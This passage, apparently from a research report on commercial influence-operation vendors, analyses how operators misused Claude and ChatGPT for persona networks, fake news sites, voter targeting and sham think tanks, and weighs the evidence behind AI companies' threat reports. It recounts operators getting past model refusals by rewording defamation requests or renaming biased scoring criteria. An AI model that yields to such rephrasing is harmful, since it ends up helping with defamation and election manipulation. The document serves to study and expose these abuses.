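Anthropic published its first influence case in April 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), a cybersecurity news site, an unidentified operator was running 100 personas on Facebook and X, which had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Each persona had a structured file listing its traits, past interactions and the themes it was meant to promote, which kept it consistent across platforms. When a real user posted something, Claude chose whether a persona should like, share or comment on it, and wrote any comment in the persona's language and voice. Claude also wrote prompts for two image generators.

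At least four campaigns ran on this system. Some personas praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others talked to Europeans about energy security or to Iranians about cultural identity, and others supported politicians and development projects in Kenya. A single client is unlikely to want all of this, and Anthropic believes a commercial service was working for several clients.

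Anthropic stressed that the system's ability to choose actions was new. This matters to the trade mostly because it could save on wages. In the estimate of a small network's costs, labour was probably the largest item, though price lists omitted it, and much of that labour is reading other people's posts and deciding which to answer. Team Jorge said it needed one operator for every 300 profiles. A system like this one could presumably manage with fewer operators per profile, though Anthropic did not publish how many people ran it.

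OpenAI had already encountered the same actor. In June 2024 it banned a network that it named "A2Z", after its frequent praise of Azerbaijan and its use of AI at nearly every stage. The operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies for fake accounts, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. The accounts' politics varied by country. One posed as an American liberal and criticised Donald Trump, while some French-language accounts supported the far-right National Rally. Part of the campaign presented the UAE as a stable place to invest, as the personas in Anthropic's case later did.

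Some of the A2Z accounts stopped posting after the ban and resumed in late August 2024. A few of their new posts looked AI-written, but OpenAI found that the text had not come from its models. In October 2025 OpenAI linked the operation Anthropic had exposed to the actor behind A2Z and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the discovery. Nothing published shows whether the August posts came from Claude.

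This is probably the best outside support for any of these cases, because OpenAI is a competitor with its own logs. However, OpenAI did not explain how it made the link, and neither company named the vendor.

### An advertising agency, an election platform and a marketer

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. Most served governments, state media or political movements, but three came from people who sell marketing or technology services.

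LKM's network was the largest of the three by output. Its roughly 70 news sites, registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts there commented on the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real reporters. The operators had it slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, add politics to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated regions without their original context. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC).

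Anthropic concludes that the network changed its politics according to who was paying, but it could not confirm any customer. The best evidence for a customer concerns the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the country's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions. Early on, most of the fake personas following the network's accounts had ties to the DRC, and the articles typically favoured the Congolese government. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

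Only 318 articles, about 3.6% of the total, concerned the DRC. The rest might be work for other clients. They might also be filler, since the operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and a site with only one subject would look odd. Or some of the network may have had no client and hoped to earn advertising money, like independent publishers of sensational falsehoods. Writing for both sides of a political argument is consistent with either a vendor serving two clients or a publisher working for itself.

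The Malaysian case is the most elaborate. Anthropic found "clear links" between the operation and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company whose view-counting dashboards Anthropic could not verify. The product was presented as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but the operator's documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

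The operators loaded census data, election results and millions of voter records into the system and used Claude to build a targeting tool for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The targeting focused on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive divisions. The system also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X, with software that made new accounts look established before use. A site called "Malaysia Pulse", registered on 10 May 2026, published genuine Malaysian reporting that Claude had rewritten, under invented bylines. It also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with their origin removed.

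The operators also produced fake intelligence dossiers accusing an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude's research found nothing to support the allegations against the people named. At one point Claude identified a dossier as material for political defamation and refused to continue, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same result. This kind of exchange is useful to a provider because someone who rephrases a refused request has shown that they understood the objection.

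The operator of BBS's platform also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, which polices disinformation, but Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded. If the attempt was serious, a seller of fake accounts was offering the regulator protection from disinformation. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) reported the allegations in Turkey on 11 September, and Koh (2026), in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds*, reported them in Malaysia the next day.

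The Kenyan operation was tiny by comparison. One person, using a marketing persona called "Elkins Marketer", had Claude write tweets praising the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Other tweets claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 general election. The same person reused the template word for word for Kenyan retail brands, turning a promotional broadcast into tweets that looked spontaneous, with a link in every fifth one.

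In this case Claude mainly added volume and a natural tone. The marketer supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and often drafts. This closely resembles the African campaigns that Cornelissen and colleagues describe. Anthropic does not know who the marketer is. It considers the work plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no sign of government involvement, so even the existence of a paying client is inferred from the marketer's profession.

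In one of the state-directed cases, Anthropic removed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, and linked it to Politology, the network whose leaked files call it "the Company". The user ran content through a local radio station and had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also scored the staff's articles and recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political bias, the user renamed the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. The case supports the leak's picture of a bureaucratic organisation that constantly measures its people, but it does not confirm the Company's boasts about elections.

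### Vendors on ChatGPT

OpenAI's clearest case of a named firm is in the Philippines. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, connects a network it calls "High Five" to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company. The user gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events, especially those involving President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. For each theme, the user then requested large numbers of comments, typically up to ten words long, in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Most of the comments praised Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte.

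The user also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably for a current client and future ones. The pitches mentioned five TikTok channels promoting the president's agenda, which OpenAI's investigators then found. All five posted the same videos with different captions. The comments came from dozens of accounts that had ten followers or fewer, had posted no videos and followed nobody. On Facebook, the comments appeared under reports by mainstream news outlets that had no part in the operation.

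So the vendor's own advertising led investigators to its work. Its claims about results deserve the usual skepticism, but investigators can check whether the channels it advertises exist.

OpenAI saw both the buyer's and the seller's side of an operation it calls "Trolling Stone". In 2025 police in Argentina arrested Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom prosecutors and press reports have described as a cult leader. ChatGPT users in several countries then began producing comments and articles that defended him or criticised the Argentine legal system. Most wrote their prompts in Russian, but one in Pakistan wrote in English, and OpenAI linked that user's activity to an unnamed "for-hire actor".

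The Pakistani user pasted in instructions and asked ChatGPT to help carry them out. They required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the user to send daily progress updates. Separately, a Russian-speaking user asked for an English translation of instructions that appeared to be for a colleague in Pakistan, covering the number of posts per day and how to make the accounts convincing. Thomas and Reyes say vendors work to this kind of quota, and OpenAI could see both the customer's side writing one and the vendor's side receiving one.

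OpenAI could also follow individual texts from draft to publication. On 26 October a Russian-speaking user edited an article that appeared to refute *Rolling Stone Argentina*'s critical coverage of Rudnev. The article came out the next day under a Spanish-speaking journalist's name, and the operation's fake accounts soon cited it in complaints under the magazine's posts about music. The operators had registered six Facebook Pages posing as Argentine news outlets on 14 and 15 October. According to Facebook, some of these Pages had administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Some of the operation's articles also appeared in real regional news outlets in Argentina, but OpenAI could not establish how they got there.

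The Russian network Rybar, best known for a Telegram channel with about 1.4 million subscribers, seems to have been looking for clients. One user linked to it asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services into English. The services included running accounts on X and Telegram, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The same user asked for edits to a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events as well as online work. Other prompts were about an information campaign in the DRC, the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and options for Madagascar that included inflaming protests.

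The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That is less than the Company spent in an average month of 2024, and a small fraction of the €6 million that Team Jorge wanted for two months in Chad. The figures cover different services, but the Rybar plan suggests that a buyer with a modest budget could at least get an offer. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the pitches, so it is possible that nobody bought the services.

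The most recent commercial case is Chinese. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who likely belonged to a social media team at a private technology company working for provincial-level government clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, reached ChatGPT through VPNs because OpenAI does not offer it in China, and posed as Americans. Their posts blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and often linked to real news stories about power prices.

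The same users attacked Chinese dissidents abroad. They also invented a group of Chinese immigrants in America (students, mothers, clerks and investors) to encourage a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube following to criticise the United States. They had ChatGPT write code for managing accounts on several platforms and polish work reports. One report contained an analysis of Facebook's groups, recommendations and advertising tools, and a plan to combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements. GoLaxy's papers contain similar plans, but these are mostly proposals, whereas OpenAI saw a contractor doing the work and found the posts on X.

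### Which cases reach the public

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including hackers and scammers as well as influence operations. Neither this figure nor Anthropic's nine cases measures how common the abuse is, because the companies choose what to publish and don't disclose how many investigations they dropped or kept private. OpenAI described the section of its October report on users linked to Chinese government entities as a limited snapshot based on a selection of its cases.

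In principle, researchers could use two companies' lists to estimate the total number of vendors, including those both companies miss. Biologists estimate the fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If OpenAI had found 20 vendors and Anthropic 15, with five on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a vendor's chance of being on the other. But AI companies tip each other off, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. They also haven't published full lists to compare.

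Vendors who run freely downloadable models on their own machines would not appear on either list. A case from Chinese law enforcement shows how large this gap could be. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described an operation with hundreds of staff that ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on local computers.

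OpenAI learned of all this because someone used its model for help with their writing. A commercial vendor with its own model and a competent editor would have left nothing for OpenAI to find. The contractor with provincial clients used ChatGPT even though good Chinese models were available, and OpenAI says it can't determine why.

Published cases therefore lean towards vendors who prefer American models and are careless with them, and towards operations that were already running. Anthropic argues that seeing the drafting stage often lets it stop an operation before it starts. Among the commercial cases, this seems true mainly of S2T, the surveillance company with the leaked brochure, whose platform Anthropic found at the pilot stage. LKM's network had already published nearly 9,000 articles, BBS's had about 1,000 accounts, and Comm&Sense's TikTok channels had been posting since mid-February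 2025.

### Checking a company's word

No outsider can read the logs, so the weight of a case depends on how much of it can be checked without them.

| Operation | How the AI company words the link to a vendor | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 personas, 2025 | A commercial service, unnamed | OpenAI's link to the A2Z actor |
| LKM | Anthropic "traced" the operation to the agency | A sample of the sites and X accounts, and an identifier for the shared deployment |
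| BBS | "Clear links" to the company | Domains, server addresses, code repositories, fake accounts |
| Kenyan marketer | A marketing persona; real identity unknown | Hashtags and posts on X |
| High Five | Activity "connected to" Comm&Sense | Five TikTok channels, comments on Facebook |
| Trolling Stone | Pakistani activity "connected to" an unnamed for-hire actor | Facebook Pages and their administrators' locations, published articles |
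| Rybar | Accounts "linked to" the network | Matching posts on Rybar's own channels |
| Data centre posts | Users "likely part of" a team at an unnamed private company | Matching posts on X |

The right-hand column is good evidence that an operation existed. With Anthropic's list of sites and the deployment identifier, another investigator can test whether LKM's outlets belong together and look for more of them. Matching text is also useful, even when operators have edited it. Some removed the long dashes that readers associate with AI writing, but the rest of the sentence still matched the logs.

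Almost none of the evidence that AI companies publish shows who the vendor was. VIGINUM published the evidence that led it to BlackCore, so readers could see that one of the links probably rested on a website builder's default addresses. Readers can't check the attributions to LKM, BBS or Comm&Sense in the same way, because the evidence linking the fake accounts to the firms is in private records that the AI companies only summarise. OpenAI doesn't explain at all how it linked the accounts to Comm&Sense. None of the three reports includes a reply from the firm it names, which most newspapers would have asked for before printing the name. The attributions may well be right, since the AI companies can see registration details and months of conversation, but for now readers have to take them on trust.

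Outside tips add some independent support to the companies' findings. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer after OpenAI told it about an actor who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban, so two companies had separately judged the behaviour suspicious. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that follows Russian mercenary networks, led Anthropic to the Bangui account. Meta tipped off OpenAI about another Russian operation, which published articles in African media under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with outside tips, which also shows that its own detection misses things.

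When All Eyes on Wagner suggests a person and Anthropic then confirms it, the two findings are less independent than they look, because Anthropic's investigators already know what they are looking for. Corrections are better evidence that outside scrutiny works. In 2024 OpenAI believed that Stop News had set up partnerships with websites in Britain. VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add pages without the sites' knowledge. OpenAI accepted this and lowered its rating of the operation's reach.

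AI companies also benefit from publishing threat reports. The reports make them look vigilant to customers and governments, and a frightening case advertises how capable the model is. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, written mainly about hacking cases, answers that cynicism breeds complacency and that only the model providers have this evidence. It also notes that the attackers in these reports mostly add AI to old methods. This counts in the companies' favour, since an advertisement would probably have claimed more novelty, but it is weaker evidence that they are unbiased in choosing which campaigns to report.

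OpenAI's June 2026 report is the hardest test, because it describes Chinese accounts criticising the data centres that OpenAI itself depends on. The report calls such infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaints about electricity prices. OpenAI acknowledges that the debate is legitimate, but a reader could easily associate opposition to data centres with Beijing.

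Part of the report covers a second group of accounts on X, which claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI calls the claim entirely false. It also says that none of these accounts seemed to have posted text from its models, so it had no special insight into this group. It linked them to a Chinese operation because they reposted that operation's accounts, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. X had already suspended the accounts that quoted the post, apparently on its own judgement. The evidence for the link is reasonable but circumstantial, and OpenAI was investigating accounts that had targeted it.

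OpenAI reported that most of the posts drew little or no engagement, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) added in its headline that the campaign had "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI could have described a bigger threat if it had wanted to invent one. Its self-interest shows more in its decision to publish a separate report on a failed campaign, under a title about AI debates, than in any particular claim about the accounts.

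Malaysia has asked Anthropic for information about the alleged operation against its voters, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), an AFP story in Danish from 18 November. If Anthropic shares its records, someone outside the company will be able to test the link to BBS. The request for a million views on the prime minister's account gives the Malaysian government a possible conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that he or his staff knew about it.

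## Operators who pose as researchers, recruit them or use their reports

Some of the prompts that AI companies have read are about how operators can use researchers. Operators have founded sham institutes and filled them with scholars' work, and have offered analysts money for advice. At least one contractor seems to have told its funders that Western investigations proved its success. Some of these operators probably work directly for a state rather than selling to clients, and in most cases nobody has published who pays them. But one of the cases below looks like a commercial job, and people who study the trade have to deal with all of them.

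### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote posts promoting the International Burke Institute (IBI), which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the institute's website was registered in February 2025 and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

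OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. If they picked the 36 at random, which they do not state, the true share of copies among such articles is probably between 82% and 98%. Some of the copies had the wrong author. The site credited an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, by Yunas Samad of Bradford University, to a professor at Nottingham. It credited a paper by Kate Hooper and two other Migration Policy Institute researchers to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and used Howell's photograph. OpenAI interprets this as an attempt to look legitimate while hiding where the articles came from. Carelessness may explain part of it, since the names Kate Hooper and Kate Howell are easy to confuse.

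Another slip pointed to the operators' language. An article about Germany referred to the three-party government, which Germans called the traffic-light coalition, as "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and an English or German speaker would be unlikely to use it.

The institute itself produced a "sovereignty index" that cast Russia in a favourable light, along with polemical reports on France, Germany, the United States and the EU. The copied scholarship probably helped the index pass as research. The operators used ChatGPT for posts on five platforms, for replies to Substack users that usually asked them to follow the institute, and for a German-language Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. OpenAI's models did not write the articles or the country reports.

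Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site's list of affiliates included at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works. None of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Meta removed related accounts after OpenAI shared information, and said the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine sites that host academic research. Those papers could do more lasting harm than the institute's own website, because scholars search such sites and may cite what they find there.

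The institute denies the allegations. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it rejected *Le Monde*'s description of it as a "real-fake Israeli think tank". It said that it operates in Israel and publishes original research as well as a library of other scholars' work, "with full source attribution". OpenAI's examples contradict the claim about attribution, and anyone can compare the articles with the originals. Brandt adds that the statement carried no person's name and that the institute lists no founder or leader.

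OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

Few people saw the posts, but the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. The website was still publishing when Brandt wrote, about a week after the exposure.

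### Dark Clark

Real people can work for a false front without knowing it, as OpenAI found in a case it reported six weeks later. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation in Latin America that the company named Dark Clark, after a persona called "Mia Clark". The operators used this persona to run the Social Research Center, which they presented as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region.

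In a commentator's newsletter, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) writes that the operators hired researchers under the name Mia Clark, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles by the centre, many of them original research. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the staff worked in good faith and did not know that Russians employed them.

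The centre's purpose is unclear. Its subject had no obvious connection with Ukraine, whose reputation the operation mainly attacked. Huo reports that the researchers interviewed experts, so the operators may have wanted the contacts, or a respectable outlet to use later. A reader who checked the articles for falsehoods would probably have found few.

OpenAI learned about the centre from the operators' internal reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write these reports to an unknown superior. Less often, they used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the fakes circulated online, and fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted some of the false claims.

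The most successful episode took place in Peru. The operators reported emailing schools in May 2026 while posing as the regional education directorate in Lima. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and one led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

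OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it has disrupted at that level. The episode is awkward for fact-checkers because one such event did take place, according to a Peruvian outlet, and the only deception was about who had asked for it.

The operators' reports are still weak evidence of who caused what, since OpenAI found that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Outsiders could find the press stories about the Peruvian event, but the account of the email comes from the operators, and OpenAI evidently accepted it. A copy of the email from one of the schools would be much better evidence.

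Ecuador was also a target. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian report, mentions schools in both Ecuador and Peru in its headline. But the operation received its rating because of the reaction from Peru and Poland, and the coverage describes nothing comparable in Ecuador.

The same boasting makes it harder to tell who ran the operation. OpenAI noticed that the operators claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, or "the Company", including graffiti in Buenos Aires against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and an invented story that he had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators also asked ChatGPT repeatedly about Politology and Wagner. If they were honest about their work, the overlap would suggest that they belonged to the Company, but people who take credit for events they did not cause might also take credit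 for a rival's work.

OpenAI pointed to possible connections but did not attribute the operation to the Company. BlackSeaNews nevertheless writes that, according to the researchers, Politology ran the campaign. The summary above Brandt's article similarly overstates the findings by saying that the operation used ChatGPT to build the Burke Institute, including its papers. Second-hand accounts of a threat report can easily leave readers more certain than the investigators were.

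### Invented experts in real outlets

An operator can claim a researcher's authority more easily by inventing a single expert. In the same October report, OpenAI described an Iranian operation called Bogus Bylines, which used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators pitched the articles to editors under seven invented names, and about a dozen outlets published almost 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial for-hire campaign but could not identify the vendor.

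Huo names two of the outlets. One is the community section of the progressive American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without staff review. The other is the British-based Middle East Monitor, which NBC News found had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. The Monitor did not respond to Huo's request for comment and has taken down the author pages.

In 2019, vendors asked about $600 to place an article in a minor outlet, so 100 placements would have cost about $60,000. An operator avoids that fee if an editor accepts their pitch. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago, before AI could make its English read as authentic. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles Category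 Four and the comments Category Two. It says that across the 30 influence operations it has exposed, content in real media has also tended to reach further than fake accounts.

After a tip from Meta, OpenAI investigated "Dr Manuel Godsin", an imaginary academic who appeared in African media and supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no trace of him in Norway's national research archive. His photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site for lawyers.

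Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026), written with the civic technology network Code for Africa, describes 44 personas similar to Godsin. Of these, 35 are ghost reporters, meaning bylines with no genuine journalist behind them, and nine are fake experts who supplied quotations. Real journalists in real outlets sometimes quoted the experts. The material appeared at 658 web addresses between 2021 and 2026, an average of about 15 per persona. Graphika has high confidence that 38 of the 44 are fabricated. The other six include names that match real experts, who may never have written or approved the articles.

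### Offers of paid consultations

Operators can try to hire researchers for their knowledge or the use of their names. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a small set of accounts, likely from China, used to draft emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong firm. The emails invited state-level American officials, and policy analysts in business and finance, to paid consultations on interpreting policy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China, although people in Hong Kong normally use traditional ones.

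They asked for every email to establish the firm's credentials, praise the recipient's public-sector background, promise bonuses and easy, confidential work, and move the conversation quickly to a video call. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile so that ChatGPT could personalise the message. A user also asked how to install software that swaps faces in live video, which would help someone pose as a fictitious consultant on the call.

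OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had sent the emails, and it saw no evidence of a reply. It acknowledges that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruitment, but it suspected an attempt to recruit sources because of the invented firm and the interest in geopolitics.

A similar case from the year before has better evidence of intent. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking users who ran front organisations, including the "Visionary Advisory Group", supposedly a consultancy in Turkey. The users themselves described the organisations as cover for collecting intelligence. They translated an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview on American economic policy and offers to pay for classified documents, and one of their accounts publicly approached a researcher on X. In Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*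 (2025), Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, described what looked like marketing materials in which the operators claimed to run fake social media campaigns and recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI could not verify the claims and had too little evidence to assess whether the private approaches worked.

Most analysts would be suspicious of Dark Clark's offer of $2,000 an hour for a chat, but a salary for research on the Indian diaspora looks like an ordinary job, and people took it. Such offers may succeed more often than the published record shows, because a researcher who accepted one in good faith would have no reason to report it.

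### The Social Design Agency and the uses of being caught

Doppelganger, the Russian campaign linked to the Social Design Agency, is known for imitating real news websites to undermine support for Ukraine. Michigan Public (2024) reported that its operators also used OpenAI's tools to translate articles and write comments in several languages. Later in 2024, a group of European newsrooms obtained internal files from the agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions.

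Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that year that the files showed a contractor presenting Western exposure as proof of success. In his view, the propagandists were misleading the Kremlin about their achievements, and anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost.

That reading fits how other operators behave. The Company's agents in Namibia reported a British envoy's denial as one of their results, and Dark Clark's operators wrote up events they had not caused. Exposure is especially attractive in a progress report because it is easier to show than a change in opinion and comes from an opponent, whom the client will not suspect of flattering the contractor.

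However, a researcher's report shows little about whether a campaign reached the audience the client paid for. Investigators look for fake accounts for a living, so they find campaigns that hardly any voters have seen. The French campaign, for example, barely spread, though VIGINUM wrote a long technical report on it.

Rid's argument explains the agency's reporting better than it justifies investigators keeping quiet. The files show what the agency wanted its funders to believe, not what they did believe or what they paid for. Without Western coverage, the agency would probably have claimed success on some other basis, such as the number of comments it had posted. To show that exposure helps contractors, researchers would need evidence that budgets rose after it, and even then the war in Ukraine would be an obvious alternative explanation.

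The effect of publicity also depends on the client. A government that wants to be seen as a threat to the West may not mind press coverage of its campaign, but a politician who hires a private firm is usually paying for secrecy and would not want to be publicly linked to the firm. After the press took an interest, BlackCore's website went offline and GoLaxy began deleting references to its national security work, which suggests that neither company thought the attention was good for business.

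### Firms on both sides

Detecting influence operations and running them require many of the same skills. Someone who can spot a fake account knows roughly what a better one would look like, and software that finds the main voices in an argument works equally well for clients who want to answer them or smear them.

The clearest public case of research mixing with influence operations is American. In December 2018, the Senate Intelligence Committee released a study of Russian social media operations by New Knowledge, a cybersecurity company. The New York Times reported the same week that New Knowledge's chief executive had taken part in a secret project during Alabama's 2017 Senate election, which imitated Russian tactics to hurt the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. An internal report on the project claimed that it had planted the idea that Russian bots were supporting Moore. The chief executive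 said the project was a research experiment too small to affect the vote, and did not recognise the claim about bots.

The case shows that someone trusted to identify Russian activity could be involved in a project that apparently faked some, but it does not show that the company's study of Russia was wrong. Anyone who cited the supposed bots as evidence of Russian interference in Alabama would have been repeating the operation's message.

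Other firms have sold monitoring and influence in one package. S2T's brochure offered both open-source intelligence and fake accounts, GoLaxy's system was designed to monitor opinion and then shape it, and BBS Bilisim's platform in Malaysia was labelled as defensive. Unlike New Knowledge, these firms were not known for publishing research on other people's operations. There is much less evidence of a company that publicly exposes covert campaigns while secretly selling them, partly because such a company would have strong reasons to hide this and the skill to do so.

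A more common problem is that researchers depend on data from companies with a stake in the findings. Graphika sells analysis to governments and corporations and says it has briefed more than 60 government agencies. Nothing suggests that it runs covert campaigns, and it discloses that Meta supported its study of African media. But a company that sells detection benefits when the threat looks large, and a platform may prefer research that finds the problem elsewhere. In the African media study, Graphika counted 113 Facebook accounts and pages as well as 138 websites, so it did not overlook Meta's service.

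Access to the evidence is also limited. Graphika's full report, which includes its attribution indicators and confidence scores, is free to download, but readers must fill out a form and agree to receive the company's communications. Those who do can check the work. A casual reader sees the heading "38 Confirmed Fabricated", although Graphika expresses only high confidence in the text below it. University researchers who build on data from Graphika, Meta or OpenAI usually can't collect it again themselves, and a company that dislikes their conclusions can decline to share more.

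One safeguard is to separate claims that rest on private data from those outsiders can test, and to ask whether the conclusion still holds without the private data. The case against the Burke Institute holds up well on this test, because anyone can find the copied articles and scholars can say whether they joined. But the evidence for the accounts' Russian origin is mostly OpenAI's logs, with some support from language errors on the website.

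### Publishing without advertising

Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies learned to do, because the reports leave a public record and give journalists, academics and other companies leads to follow. The Burke case supports her argument, since OpenAI's tip helped Meta find related activity, and scholars whose names the site had used could find out and object.

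Silence would also hurt the people involved. The Social Research Center's staff, for example, presumably wanted to know who was paying them. Still, it is reasonable to worry about advertising, and to worry that constant reports of foreign meddling lead people to distrust genuine elections and see trolls behind every opinion they dislike.

Researchers reduce both risks by publishing an operation's reach alongside its methods. OpenAI now gives most of its influence cases a category on the Breakout Scale, and a vendor has little use for a report showing that hardly anyone saw its posts. This works less well for successful campaigns. Dark Clark's operators could show their superior a Category Five rating from an American company, which would be more persuasive than anything they wrote themselves. Investigators should still publish such ratings, but they should also explain which part of the operation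 earned them. Dark Clark's rating came from the trick on the schools, and the centre's 60 articles had little to do with it.

Researchers who receive an unexpected invitation can check the funder before they accept. OpenAI notes that legitimate recruiters usually give verifiable details of the employer and the job, offer reasonable pay and move more slowly. Calling someone on the Burke Institute's list of affiliates would have exposed it quickly. The Social Research Center would have been harder to expose, because its staff were real and would have vouched for it honestly. Asking where their salaries came from would have been more useful, but an employee might feel awkward doing so.

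Some researchers also withhold brand names. Recorded Future gave the two vendors it hired code names, and the NATO centre in Riga uses labels such as RU1, so readers can't use either publication to find a vendor. This makes sense for test purchases, which are meant to show what the market sells. It makes less sense when a firm is accused of interfering in an election, because other victims can't recognise the firm, journalists can't test the attribution, and the firm keeps its reputation for discretion. In those cases researchers can name the company and leave out its prices, its client list and its claims about elections won, unless they have checked them.

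## How far the evidence identifies the client

Investigators can often name a vendor but seldom find out who hired it. Readers easily miss the difference because a statement that a firm was "behind" a campaign can combine answers to four separate questions.

Investigators first ask whether the accounts belong together, which shared servers or simultaneous comments can show. They then try to find out who runs the accounts, which usually depends on a mistake, such as a developer's name left on a login page.

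It is much harder to establish who paid, because a client can agree the job in a meeting and pay by bank transfer without touching the social media accounts. Evidence of who paid comes from contracts, payment records and the recollections of people who took part. To show that a state directed the operation, investigators also need orders from officials, or reports that the operators sent to them. Payment and direction don't always go together. A ministry can pay a vendor and let it choose the messages, and a businessman can pay for a campaign that pleases a government without any official asking for it.

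France officially separates technical analysis from attribution to a foreign power. A French official told a parliamentary hearing in May that the analysis comes first and attribution follows (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2026).

### Where the main cases stop

The words in quotation marks are the investigators' own, with VIGINUM's translated from French.

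| Case | Do the accounts belong together? | Who runs them? | Who paid? | Did a state direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
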